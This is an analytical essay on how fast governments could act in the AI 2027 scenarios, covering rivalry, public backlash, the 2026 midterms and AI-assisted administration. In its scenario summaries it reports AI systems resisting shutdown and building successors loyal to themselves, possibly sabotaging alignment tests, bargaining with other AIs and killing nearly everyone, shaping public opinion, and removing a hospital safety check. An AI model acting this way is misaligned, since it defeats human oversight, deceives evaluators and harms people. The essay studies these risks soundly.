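OpenBrain loses its lead as a result, so in November the president uses the Defense Production Act to close the most advanced projects of five rival American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. The company's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. In the scenario, this is legally possible because the rivals' chief executives agree to it in return for seats in the new organization.

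In December, diplomats consider a pause, a joint research project, an international regulator and war, but the two governments do nothing. In February 2028, the president decides to aim for outright victory. Both countries announce special economic zones, where ordinary rules don't apply and robot factories can grow quickly. In July they accept a treaty that their AIs have negotiated and start replacing their chips with ones that can run only treaty-abiding AI.

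In the race ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 to carry on. If two members had switched sides, the vote would have gone the other way. OpenBrain makes a few superficial fixes, and Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4. By November, DeepCent is three months behind, and China offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why America should stop when it is winning, and he agrees with them. The government never merges the American companies.

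In 2028, generals on both sides put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of military decisions because each side's AI warns of the other side's weapons. The special economic zones appear in this ending too. In 2029, the two countries make peace, but the deal is actually a bargain between their AIs, and in 2030 the AI that results from it kills nearly everyone.

### Why a short delay costs so much

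Safety tests, procurement rules, legislative debate and consultation with allies all slow government decisions. Rivalry gives each government a reason to drop these steps, and that reason becomes stronger as AI speeds up research, because a rival can make more progress during the same delay.

In August 2027, OpenBrain's research speed multiplier is 25. In two months it therefore makes

2 months × 25 = 50 months

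of ordinary algorithmic progress, or a little over four years. An official who asks for two months of safety tests is asking the country to give up four years of research. In early 2026, the same request would have cost three months.

However, the AI Futures Project estimates that about half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from more compute, which the multiplier doesn't speed up. If compute keeps growing at its usual rate, a multiplier of 25 makes AI as a whole improve about 13 times faster, the average of 25 and 1. Two months would then bring about as much progress as 26 months at the ordinary rate.

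| Date in AI 2027 | Research speed multiplier | Two months of work on algorithms, at the ordinary pace | Two months of all AI progress, at the ordinary pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | 3 months | 2.5 months |
| March 2027 | 4 | 8 months | 5 months |
| August 2027 | 25 | 50 months | 26 months |
| September 2027 | 50 | 100 months | 51 months |

The figure of 50 months also exaggerates OpenBrain's lead in August. OpenBrain's multiplier was lower in June and July, so it made less than 50 months of progress in that time. DeepCent's multiplier is only 10, so it would need five months to make 50 months of progress. If OpenBrain stopped completely, its lead would probably last more than two months but less than five, because DeepCent would speed up as its AI improved. In the slowdown ending, the lead is gone by December, about two months after the vote.

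Officials in the story fear a rival's research lead because they believe better AI means military dominance. They worry that a six-month advantage in cyberwarfare could leave a country blind and defenseless. This is why the AI Futures Project thinks the race can end only in war, a deal, or what amounts to surrender by the country that is behind. If defenses were easier to build than attacks, or if nuclear weapons still deterred everyone, a government could fall four years behind in algorithms without losing its independence, and would have much less reason to hurry.

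### Turning a research lead into factories

Better algorithms have to be turned into weapons and machines before they can decide a conflict. AI 2027 bases its estimate of robot production on the American car industry, which makes about a million cars a month. If OpenBrain bought 10% of the plants and converted them, it might produce 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion at this point in the scenario, so it could buy $50 billion worth of factories with half a percent of its shares.

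AI 2027 bases its factory conversion on the Second World War, when the United States and other countries switched car plants to making planes and tanks, and redirected raw materials and transport to match. In the scenario, the conversion happens about five times faster because superintelligent AI tells each worker which part to install and keeps track of every supplier. AI 2027 admits that no country has ever converted assembly lines this quickly. It cites a claim by Nvidia's chief executive that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centers in about a tenth of the normal time, but takes it "with a massive grain of salt".

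Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, gives a sense of what five times faster would mean. Ford broke ground in the spring of 1941 and was making about one bomber an hour by 1944. Three years divided by five is a little over seven months, so if work started in February 2028, the factories would be running well by September, which is fast but not absurd. In the slowdown ending, however, production reaches a million robots a month by mid-2028. If plants could make one robot in place of each car, this would take the equivalent of every car plant in the country, so most of the increase would have to come from new factories or from machines much simpler than cars. In the race ending, production reaches a million a month at the end of 2028, which is easier to believe.

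After that, the robots build more factories. The world economy's doubling time, or how long it takes to double in size, is about 20 years today. The AI Futures Project gives the robot economy a doubling time of about a year. As a rough check, the group points out that Tesla's Shanghai factory makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons, while the factory itself probably weighs well under a million tons. But the factory doesn't make its own steel, chips or machine tools. For the robot economy to double in a year, the whole supply chain would have to double, including the mines. The group thinks robots could eventually do this too, and until then the zones would buy what they need from the human economy.

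In the wartime precedent, the American government stopped the production of civilian cars in early 1942, within weeks of the attack on Pearl Harbor, when hardly anyone would have objected. In AI 2027, nobody has attacked America when the special economic zones open. The scenario relies on money instead. Factory owners expect huge profits, and displaced workers come for the high pay. Money could be enough for the factories, but the zones also need exemptions from environmental, planning and labor rules. Many of these are state and city rules, which the president can't waive alone.

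### What the story depends on

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's political power comes from its lead of three to nine months over its American competitors. When they ask in July 2027 for rules to slow OpenBrain down, the president is already on OpenBrain's side. In reality, the leading American companies were only about zero to two months apart, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

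In January 2026, the AI Futures Project published a variant by Steven Veld in which OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it. The companies release their models sooner because they need customers and investors. One model updates a hospital's software and removes a safety check, and four patients die. Congress then passes a long-debated law that makes companies hand over their models for national security tests. When OpenBrain's best model comes under suspicion, the president can order it shut down because a rival has a model that is nearly as good, and he does. He also uses the Defense Production Act to move most of OpenBrain's compute to the rival.

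Close competition therefore makes it harder for a company to slow down, because it would lose to domestic rivals as well as to China. It also lets the government discipline one company without stopping the whole country's AI development. Veld was surprised that his story still ended much as the slowdown ending does, with a treaty and a new AI to enforce it. The variant is a weak test of what competition does, though, because he also made the American government more competent, made AI safety slightly easier, and had Agent-4 fight back when in danger of being shut down.

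The story also depends on leaders taking superintelligence seriously early enough to act. China's leader has to believe in it by mid-2026, based on models that can still do only short tasks reliably. In Washington, most officials underestimate AI until August 2027, except for a few dozen who have seen the secret models. If those few doubted what they saw for another six months, most of the political events would happen after the technical ones, and OpenBrain would have superintelligence before the government had a plan.

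AI 2027 assumes that rivalry makes governments decide faster. Even in its own story, this is true mainly of decisions that one side can take alone. Washington can launch cyberattacks, tighten export controls or open a factory zone without China's agreement. A pause requires both countries to agree, and their rivalry prevents that. The race ending has no pause, and the slowdown ending has no agreement until superintelligent AIs work one out.

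Rivalry does not always speed up decisions, as Congress showed in the summer of 2025. Republicans had proposed that states suspend their AI regulations for ten years to receive funding for AI infrastructure. Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Amazon argued that state rules could make the country fall behind China, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Senate Removes 'AI Moratorium' Provision from Trump Tax Cut Bill*. The Senate removed the proposal on July 1 by 99 votes to 1, as Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025) recounts. Senators from both parties had heard the argument about China but would not leave the industry without state oversight when there were hardly any federal rules. The special economic zones would presumably meet the same objection.

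Even when Congress acts on China, it keeps its usual timetable. A House committee's draft spending bill for 2027 would give the State Department 180 days after the bill becomes law to report on Chinese AI and compare it with American systems, according to the South China Morning Post's *US draft bill targets Beijing’s AI rise*. At a multiplier of 25, the companies would make more than 12 years of ordinary algorithmic progress in those 180 days.

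A fair reply is that nobody in 2025 or 2026 had AI that sped up research 25 times, so legislators had no emergency to respond to. But this reply also makes the theory hard to test in advance. If rivalry shortens decisions only once AI greatly speeds up research, a slow Congress in 2026 doesn't refute the theory, and the important decisions would already be under way by the time anyone could refute it.

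### How the predictions have scored

Co-author Eli Lifland says in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail. That much detail makes the exact story unlikely, so the 6 to 4 vote is not a prediction in the same sense as the figure for a company's revenue.

The February 2026 grading mostly covers figures of that sort. The AI Futures Project compared how far each quantity had moved in reality with how far it had moved in the story, so a score of 100% would mean reality was exactly on schedule. The overall score for 2025 was about 65%. OpenAI's revenue reached roughly $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion forecast, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. The best model scored 74.5% on a programming test, below the 85% forecast for mid-2025. The project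 also concluded that it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research when the story began.

Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about compute, which was mostly on schedule, so counting each prediction equally would have raised the average score to 75%. The authors averaged over categories instead, which gave them a lower score. But they still graded their own predictions and chose which quantities to predict.

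In August, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. At 75%, AI would take over programming at the leading company in the middle of 2027, a few months later than in the story. The authors' own forecasts have moved in both directions:

- During 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone slipped to late 2029.
- By April 2026 he had brought it forward to mid-2028, and Lifland had shortened his own forecast by a similar amount, as the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains.
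- In August, three separate methods, based on the speed of programmers, company revenue and the length of tasks AI can finish, gave similar dates, and the forecasts became slightly shorter again.

The forecasting company FutureSearch helped with the original forecast and was more skeptical than its authors. A year later, in *AI 2027 Update* (2026), the company's forecaster moved his date for AI that outperforms the best programmers from 2032 to 2031, partly because the length of tasks AI could finish was doubling every four months, down from an earlier estimate of five and a half. In November, the evaluator METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026).

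None of this tests the political predictions, which need to be tracked separately. Since August, the AI Futures Project has said explicitly that its dates assume development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

| Prediction in AI 2027 | Kind | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI starts to speed up programming at AI companies, early 2026 | Capability | Happened, though the effect on research as a whole is smaller than in the story |
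| Training to write code also makes AI a good hacker, late 2025 | Capability | Happened, most clearly with Mythos in April 2026 |
| China's best models are about six months behind, mid-2026 | Capability | Close: about seven months in August |
| American rivals are three to nine months behind the leader | Capability | Wrong: zero to two months |
| China begins to nationalize AI research, mid-2026 | Political | No sign of it by August |
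| The Pentagon quietly contracts with the leading company, late 2026 | Political | Happened early and then broke down in public |
| China steals a leading model, February 2027 | Political | Not yet due |
| The Defense Production Act merges American compute, November 2027 | Political | Not yet due |

FutureSearch found an "unnerving number of parallels" between AI 2027 and American politics. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and officials later threatened to use the Defense Production Act against it. In the story, the government pushes out individual employees who sympathize with AI safety, and in reality it tried to exclude a whole company that had made safety its purpose. These similarities are real, but anyone who looks for matches after the event will find some. The Pentagon threatened to use the law to remove limits on a product, while the president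 in AI 2027 uses it to pool computers to compete with China. Rivalry with China was not the immediate cause of the Pentagon's threat.

The same review noted that China had hardly featured in the year's events and counted this as evidence against a major role for it later. The AI Futures Project also judged in August that the chapter titled "China Wakes Up" was less accurate than the preceding chapter on programming. The group thinks it would probably have heard if the Communist Party had merged the country's AI projects. This is the most serious error so far for the political story, because an American president who isn't racing a unified Chinese project has less reason to build one of his own. China could keep such a project secret for a while, but it would have difficulty hiding the movement of most of its new AI chips to one site.

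The theft is harder to judge. In the story, OpenBrain is secure against criminal gangs by 2026 but not against a determined government. The authors doubted in August that Anthropic and OpenAI were secure even against gangs, since neither company was secure against its own AI agents. A theft in 2027 is therefore still believable. It would test the theory much better than anything in 2026 has, because the response in the story comes within days.

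### The rivalry in 2026

The closest event to the theft so far is a dispute over distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On September 8, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Chinese officials had defended distillation in July talks as a standard technique. An American official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

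In AI 2027, the government learns of the theft in a single morning and has no doubt about who did it. Distillation happens gradually, through products that the American companies sell. It is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. Officials first had to decide whether it was an attack, and their public response was an advisory. An ambiguous offense gives officials little reason to bypass their usual procedures.

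Distillation also reduces the lead of a company that sells its best model, because rivals can learn from that model. The company loses much less of its lead if it keeps the model for its own research, as OpenBrain does for much of 2027. If American officials come to believe that distillation is the main problem, they may encourage companies to hold back their best models, which would bring reality closer to the story.

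American chip policy has been less consistent than in AI 2027, where the White House simply tightens the controls. After concerns about shipments of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the AI Overwatch Act, which would give two congressional committees 30 days to review and possibly block export licenses, according to China Economic Review's *US House passes bill to give Congress authority over Nvidia exports* (2026). Rivalry with China led legislators to propose an extra step in a decision the executive could otherwise make alone. The step is meant to delay sales to China, but it would also be a check on the president, which the story leaves out.

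Tightening export controls further may also achieve less than it used to. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) concludes that the controls impose measurable costs and that Chinese companies have not fully got around them in frontier AI. But Chinese adaptation is now institutionalized, so each new restriction achieves less and costs American firms more revenue.

Legislators have tried to speed up military AI and restrain it at the same time. On June 10, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill that urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the same bill emphasizes human judgment and ultimate human responsibility. In the race ending, the generals drop the requirement for human judgment and responsibility because they think keeping it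 will lose them the war.

China has begun to guard AI, though more bureaucratically than in AI 2027. On October 16, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers restricted models that companies deploy overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse.

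One part of MOFCOM's new rules took effect before the list was final. Exporters have to register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). A ministry could do this quickly with an administrative rule, much as the White House restricted new models in June. Merging the companies, as China's leader does in the story, would be far harder.

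The companies' finances are one reason. Asia Society found that Chinese customers pay little for text and general assistants, so Chinese laboratories increasingly depend on revenue from abroad. The exemption for websites and programming interfaces fits this because it lets them keep selling there. A government that kept its best models inside a guarded zone would have to replace that foreign revenue with state money, and its leaders would first need to believe that the race was worth the expense.

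## How public anger and elections speed up politics

Voters can hurry a government as much as a foreign rival can. If many people lose their jobs, a company hides something alarming, or a noisy data center goes up at the edge of town, unease that people had mostly kept to themselves can become open opposition. Politicians who want to keep their seats then compete to respond.

Public opinion can change within weeks, but elections come on fixed dates. In the United States, a shock at a random moment will come, on average, one year before the next congressional election and two years before the next presidential one.

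### Why opposition can appear suddenly

The economist Timur Kuran, in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), explained how opinion can look settled for years and then shift quickly. People often hide what they think because they could suffer socially for being honest. Speaking out becomes safer as more people do it. Each person therefore has a threshold, the amount of open opposition they need to see before they join in. It depends on how strongly they object and how much they fear the consequences.

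Suppose ten neighbors privately dislike a planned data center, a warehouse of computers that runs AI and other online services. One of them will object at a public meeting whatever the others do. The rest will object only after a certain number of people already have, and their thresholds, including the first neighbor's zero, are

0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9

The first neighbor speaks and nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two objectors. Then a high electricity bill annoys one of the neighbors with a threshold of two, and her threshold drops to one:

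0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9

Now she joins the first objector. Two objectors are enough to bring in the third neighbor, three bring in the fourth, and so on until all ten are objecting. Visible opposition has gone from 10% to 100%, although only one neighbor's feelings have changed. If the bill had instead annoyed the last neighbor and lowered his threshold from nine to eight, visible opposition would have stayed at 10%.

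Kuran applied the theory to Eastern Europe in 1989, when communist governments that had seemed secure fell within months. In a survey soon afterward, 76% of East Germans said the revolution had totally surprised them. Since nobody can observe the thresholds in advance, the theory is much better at explaining why such changes are surprising than at predicting the next one.

The idea that people hide their real opinions fits AI only partly, because Americans readily tell pollsters they dislike it. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in early March 2026, 26% had a positive view of AI and 46% a negative one. Fortune (2026) noted that only the Democratic Party and Iran had worse net ratings among the subjects polled. People are more likely to hide their willingness to act. A candidate may keep quiet for fear of the industry's campaign money, and an employee may do so to avoid seeming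 out of date.

Public events can show people that others agree with them. In May, graduates in Florida booed a real estate executive who told them that AI was the next Industrial Revolution, and the video spread widely (Axios, *An AI hate wave is here*, 2026). Nolan's *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* (2026) had reported in April that some opposition to AI was starting to turn violent.

### Anger in AI 2027 and AI 2040

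AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes a 10,000-person protest against AI in Washington in late 2026. The job market for junior programmers is in turmoil by then, even though the stock market has risen 30% in a year. By July 2027, 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove. The White House offers job training and unemployment insurance, points to the stock market and continues its AI race with China.

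In AI 2027, public anger affects the decision about Agent-4 only after the whistleblower's leak in October. By then, 20% of Americans call AI the country's most important problem, and many legislators say that stopping it is their top priority. The anger forces officials to make a decision but doesn't determine which one they make. In the slowdown ending, it helps persuade the Oversight Committee to slow down. In the race ending, the public is just as angry, but the committee carries on.

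The 2028 election changes what politicians promise. By March, every presidential candidate supports some kind of safety net for people who lose their jobs. In May, both parties promise these people a basic income, a regular cash payment from the state. But in the slowdown ending, superintelligence arrives in April and the treaty with China in July, so the biggest decisions have been made before anyone votes in November. Public anger might not last until then, because in May OpenBrain releases a superhuman AI with instructions to improve the public's opinion of AI.

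AI 2040 leaves more time, and although the difference is less than two years, it is enough for the 2028 election to matter. According to SmarterX, an AI education company, Congress in that scenario passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027 that changes little, and AI becomes the biggest topic of the 2028 race. By then the data centers under construction cost twice the American military budget. The AI Futures Project thinks superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the two governments did nothing, so a president who took office in January 2029 would have at least 11 months to act.

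Anger could also slow the technology itself. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* suggests that an outcry over job losses could lead to a temporary ban on releasing AI that can take over whole jobs. Such AI would probably need to keep learning as it worked, and that ability may also be the most likely route to AGI, so the ban might delay AGI as well. But it would not stop a company from using the AI for its own research.

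### An economic shock that Congress can't keep up with

Job losses are mostly in the background in AI 2027, but they are the main subject of CitriniResearch's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence*, better known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". The investment research firm published it in February 2026 as a memo from June 2028, and called it a scenario, not a prediction. In the memo, unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 index of American shares has fallen 38% from its peak in October 2026.

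The slump is self-reinforcing. A company that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI, saving $15 million overall. The people it dismissed buy less, so other companies lose sales and also replace staff with AI to save money. In an ordinary recession, companies invest less when sales fall, which would slow the spread of AI, but here they buy more of it because it is cheaper than the people it replaces.

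Professionals lose their jobs first, which makes the economic effect larger because the top tenth of earners account for more than half of American consumer spending. A product manager who earned $180,000 now drives for Uber for $45,000, and drivers' wages fall as other laid-off professionals do the same. Federal tax revenue falls 12% below the official projection just as more people need help.

Two bills are before Congress. The Transition Economy Act would pay displaced workers, funded by borrowing and a tax on the computing that AI uses. The Shared AI Prosperity Act would give the public a claim on the returns from AI and pay dividends to households. Neither has passed. Some on the right call the transfers Marxism, and some on the left suspect that the AI companies helped write the tax. The economic shock produces protests much faster than laws, and a movement called Occupy Silicon Valley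 blockades the San Francisco offices of Anthropic and OpenAI for three weeks.

Officials who already have the necessary powers also act faster than Congress. When large loans to software companies start to default in the third quarter of 2027, state insurance regulators in New York and Iowa act by November to make insurers hold more capital against such loans.

The stalled bills are probably the weakest part of the politics. Congress passed large relief or stimulus laws in 2008, 2009 and 2020, and it seems unlikely to do nothing about 10% unemployment in an election year. CitriniResearch answers that people accepted the enormous deficits of the Covid years because they expected them to end, whereas workers replaced by AI may never get their old wages back. This is a good reason to expect a long fight over a permanent tax and dividend, but a weaker reason to expect no emergency checks.

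Critics also disputed the essay's economics. Four days after the essay came out, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reported that Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, had accused it of ignoring macroeconomic fundamentals. When Platformer (2026) reviewed the evidence, American unemployment had been steady at 4.3% for three months, and hiring in May had beaten expectations. AI was the leading reason technology companies gave for job cuts, but some executives may blame AI because investors like to hear it.

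So the backlash of 2026 grew without mass unemployment. People could fear for their jobs, but what they could see was data centers.

### The midterm elections of 2026

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers and favored limits in 40 of them (Stanciuc 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). More than half of the measures were in Ohio, where four towns banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts and five, including Granville and Piqua, banned them outright (Trapnell 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Even the 25-megawatt limit would keep out a leading AI company's main sites. In AI 2027, OpenBrain needs six gigawatts in 2026, 240 times that limit.

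The result exaggerates how united Americans are, since such measures tend to appear where opponents are already organized. But the opposition extends beyond those towns. In an October Bowling Green State University poll that Trapnell cites, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers.

It is less clear that people were voting against AI. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) names electricity costs, local control and the speed of building as the main concerns. A company could address some of these by paying for its own power plant or building in a less populated area, but neither would satisfy someone who fears superintelligence.

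Candidates took up the issue, as the theory predicts. Democrat Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, called his Republican opponent "the face of data centers". In Texas, Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end a sales tax exemption for data centers that may cost the state $3.3 billion, and Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had urged her opponent, the sitting governor, to halt new projects until the legislature could meet. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) quotes a local organizer who said that rural voters connected the tax breaks with the closing of their schools.

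Democrats won control of Congress. Super PACs, which can spend unlimited money on elections, had backed candidates friendly to AI, but they struggled to turn that spending into victories, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026).

Of the 15 House Republicans who lost their seats, 13 had pro-AI records, but this may reflect how common such records were in the party rather than punishment for supporting AI. If 85% of all House Republicans had such records, a random group of 15 would contain about 13 of them. The losers were not a random group, because incumbents lose mostly in competitive seats, and colleagues with the same records in safe seats kept their jobs. The president's party also usually loses seats in a midterm. A fair test would compare Republicans with and without pro-AI records in equally competitive seats, but 15 defeats are too few for that.

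One pollster found that AI drove only about 1% of votes. In a House race with 250,000 voters, that is 2,500 people. If all of them switched from the Republican to the Democrat, the margin would move by 5,000 votes, or two percentage points. That could decide a few close races but not produce a national landslide, and the effect would be smaller if some of these people switched the other way or would have chosen the same candidate anyway.

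The figure could also be too low. A voter angry about an electricity bill might give the cost of living as the reason, even if a data center had raised the bill. Politicians also respond to an issue before it decides many elections. A legislator who believes a colleague lost his seat because of AI may change position even if the belief is wrong. In Kuran's terms, the midterms probably lowered politicians' thresholds more than voters', because they showed that a candidate could attack the industry and win.

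### Widely disliked, but seldom the main issue

Polls from autumn 2026 clearly show that American opinion leans against AI. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of adults said so, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% said AI was developing too slowly. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) compared five surveys and found this pattern in all of them.

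These questions measure what people think of AI when asked, but not its salience, which is how much it matters to them compared with other issues. People can worry about AI's threat to human survival and still vote based on other concerns, such as grocery prices. Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm, surveyed 8,559 people in January and found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance.

The election forecaster Nate Silver argued in 2026 that people underestimate AI's political impact. One reason to agree is that AI threatens the work of lawyers, journalists and programmers, who are better placed than most workers to protest publicly. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire goes further and predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue of the 2028 presidential election. He admits this will sound absurd to most Americans, since AI doesn't appear in Gallup's latest list of the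 most important issues.

Skeptics reply that people who follow AI closely tend to overestimate how much everyone else thinks about it. A comment on *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* describes AI as widely disliked but very low in salience, and points out that a third of voters consider the economy most important. This described early 2026 well, but it is less useful as a forecast because salience can change faster than opinion. Gallup found that 46% of Americans named terrorism as the top problem in October 2001, when hardly anyone had named it before the September 11 attacks. In AI 2027, the share naming AI jumps to 20% after a frightening leak, which looks fairly modest by comparison. Blue Rose Research also found that AI had gained more importance in the previous year than any other issue.

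The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether something will happen to make AI urgent to ordinary people. The break-in at Hugging Face in July evidently did not make it urgent enough to be a leading reason for people's votes in November. Large job losses probably would make AI urgent, but they might appear in polls as worry about the economy, and a government could respond with unemployment benefits without doing anything about AI.

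### Vetoes, lawsuits and new institutions

Opponents of AI have so far been much better at blocking projects than at creating policy. A local ban on data centers passes quickly because residents only have to agree that they don't want one built, not on how to tax AI or who should test it. But a company can move its project to another county, and even a large number of local bans would not amount to a national policy.

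Popular support alone has not produced one either. More than 70% of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators involved in AI policy in May 2025, according to *As the US Midterms Approach*, and in December another poll found that support for more regulation exceeded opposition by 48 points. President Trump nevertheless signed an order against state AI rules, which was a priority of the industry. While few people chose candidates based on AI, politicians risked little by ignoring public opinion on it.

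Some opponents have gone to court instead. On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026). On November 16, California brought its narrower suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

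The nonprofits are asking for a whole industry to be stopped. A judge could in principle order a temporary halt within months, but it would be surprising if a court did so under a law about business practices. California's claim is more ordinary because it concerns a single incident, and a public authority backs it.

Lawsuits sometimes create lasting rules. Mississippi sued the tobacco companies in 1994 to recover the cost of treating smokers, and other states followed. In 1998, 46 states reached a settlement that restricted cigarette advertising and made the companies pay about $206 billion over 25 years. Congress had failed to pass anything comparable. But the process took more than four years, and the companies were still selling much the same product afterward.

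The Great Depression is the best evidence that anger and an election can together change institutions quickly. The stock market crashed in October 1929, and the Democrats gained enough seats in the 1930 midterms to take control of the House soon afterward. President Hoover stayed in office, and in 1932 he vetoed a large relief bill before signing a smaller one. By early 1933, about a quarter of American workers had no job. Franklin Roosevelt became president that March, Congress passed an emergency banking law five days later, and about 15 major laws followed within 100 days. Social Security came in 1935. Public anger had produced little federal action for more than three years, but then the changes came faster than in almost any other period of American history.

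Democrats in 2026 are in a similar position to Democrats in 1930. They will control Congress from January 2027, but Trump can veto their bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Senator Ed Markey has promised technology executives so many subpoenas that they will need to "plant new forests". Subpoenas can expose a scandal and make voters care more about the issue, but setting up a regulator takes a law.

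There may be more agreement by 2029 on what to do. In *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI*, Gardels sees Democrats, Republicans and the big technology companies converging on the idea of a public stake in the wealth from AI. If they agree, a new president could move quickly, as Roosevelt did. That would be too late to influence the arrival of superintelligence on the timetable of AI 2027, but just in time on that of AI 2040.

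## How far AI could speed up government itself

A government that wants to act still needs time to write rules, hear objections, hire staff and process applications. Roosevelt's Congress could pass a major law in days, but carrying one out could take years. Social Security became law in August 1935 but didn't pay its first monthly benefits until January 1940. If AI could do most of this administrative work, institutions might keep up with the technology even without pressure from a foreign rival or an angry public.

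Much of the work of government is reading, writing and calculation. An official who drafts a rule studies the evidence, estimates the costs, writes the text and answers critics. Between these steps, the file waits until somebody has time for it. AI can do many of these tasks in minutes. It can also shorten the waits, because an agency that rents one AI reviewer can rent 10,000 copies.

### Advisers, officials and negotiators in AI 2027

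In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, American leaders give AI more and more of the government's work during 2028. By February, OpenBrain's model Safer-3 outperforms top human experts at nearly every cognitive task, and the president asks it about geopolitics. The AI Futures Project imagines 400,000 copies thinking 75 times as fast as a human. The copies keep reports ready on the 100 questions a leader is most likely to ask, and they answer unexpected questions 100 times faster than the best human analysts.

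Fast advice from an AI doesn't guarantee a fast agreement. Safer-3 lays out three strategies toward China: hold back, race for victory or make a deal. After consulting his human advisers and the Oversight Committee, the president decides to race. He accepts a deal in July, five months after Safer-3 first described one.

The negotiations are quick. At a summit in June, some American delegates get advice through earpieces from a newer model, Safer-4, and the Chinese delegates have laptops connected to DeepCent-2. The delegates observe the formalities while the AIs guide the talks. In July, the two AIs bargain directly, without the emotions and old grievances of human diplomats, and divide the resources of space roughly according to each side's power. Because neither trusts the other, they agree to design a new AI, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce the deal, and chips that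 can run only Consensus-1.

By October, copies of Safer-4 manage the economic transition so well that people are happy to be replaced at work. Other copies help the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, and new treatments arrive every week.

Competition between officials sets the pace of adoption, most clearly in the race ending. Almost everyone in Washington with access to the AI adviser talks to it for hours a day. No law has to require this, because those who refuse lose out to rivals who use it. Users would find losing access as disabling as having to work without a laptop and being abandoned by a best friend.

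Even in this story, replacing the chips takes several months after the AIs have settled the treaty. The AIs, though very fast, also can't settle an argument over whether DeepCent-2 is misaligned, because neither government believes the other's AI. In June, American diplomats warn that DeepCent-2 probably is misaligned and offer tests to prove it. The Chinese run the tests, DeepCent-2 passes, and the Americans reply that it may have sabotaged them.

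### A formula for the limit

A process can't finish sooner than the part of it that nobody can hurry. Suppose a share *s* of the total time is fixed and AI makes everything else run *k* times faster. The whole process then speeds up by

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that can be divided among them.

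Take a regulation that needs 24 months, of which six are fixed waiting. The fixed share is 6/24, or 0.25. If AI does the rest 50 times faster, 18 months of work shrink to 0.36 months, or about 11 days, and the regulation takes

6 + 18/50 = 6.36 months

or about 6.4. The formula gives a speedup of 1/(0.25 + 0.75/50), which is about 3.8, even though the AI works 50 times faster.

| Speed of the flexible work | Fixed waiting | Total time | Overall speedup |
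|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 months | 24 months | 1 |
| 5 times faster | 6 months | 9.6 months | 2.5 |
| 50 times faster | 6 months | 6.4 months | 3.8 |
| Instant | 6 months | 6 months | 4 |
| 50 times faster | 3 months | 3.4 months | 7.1 |

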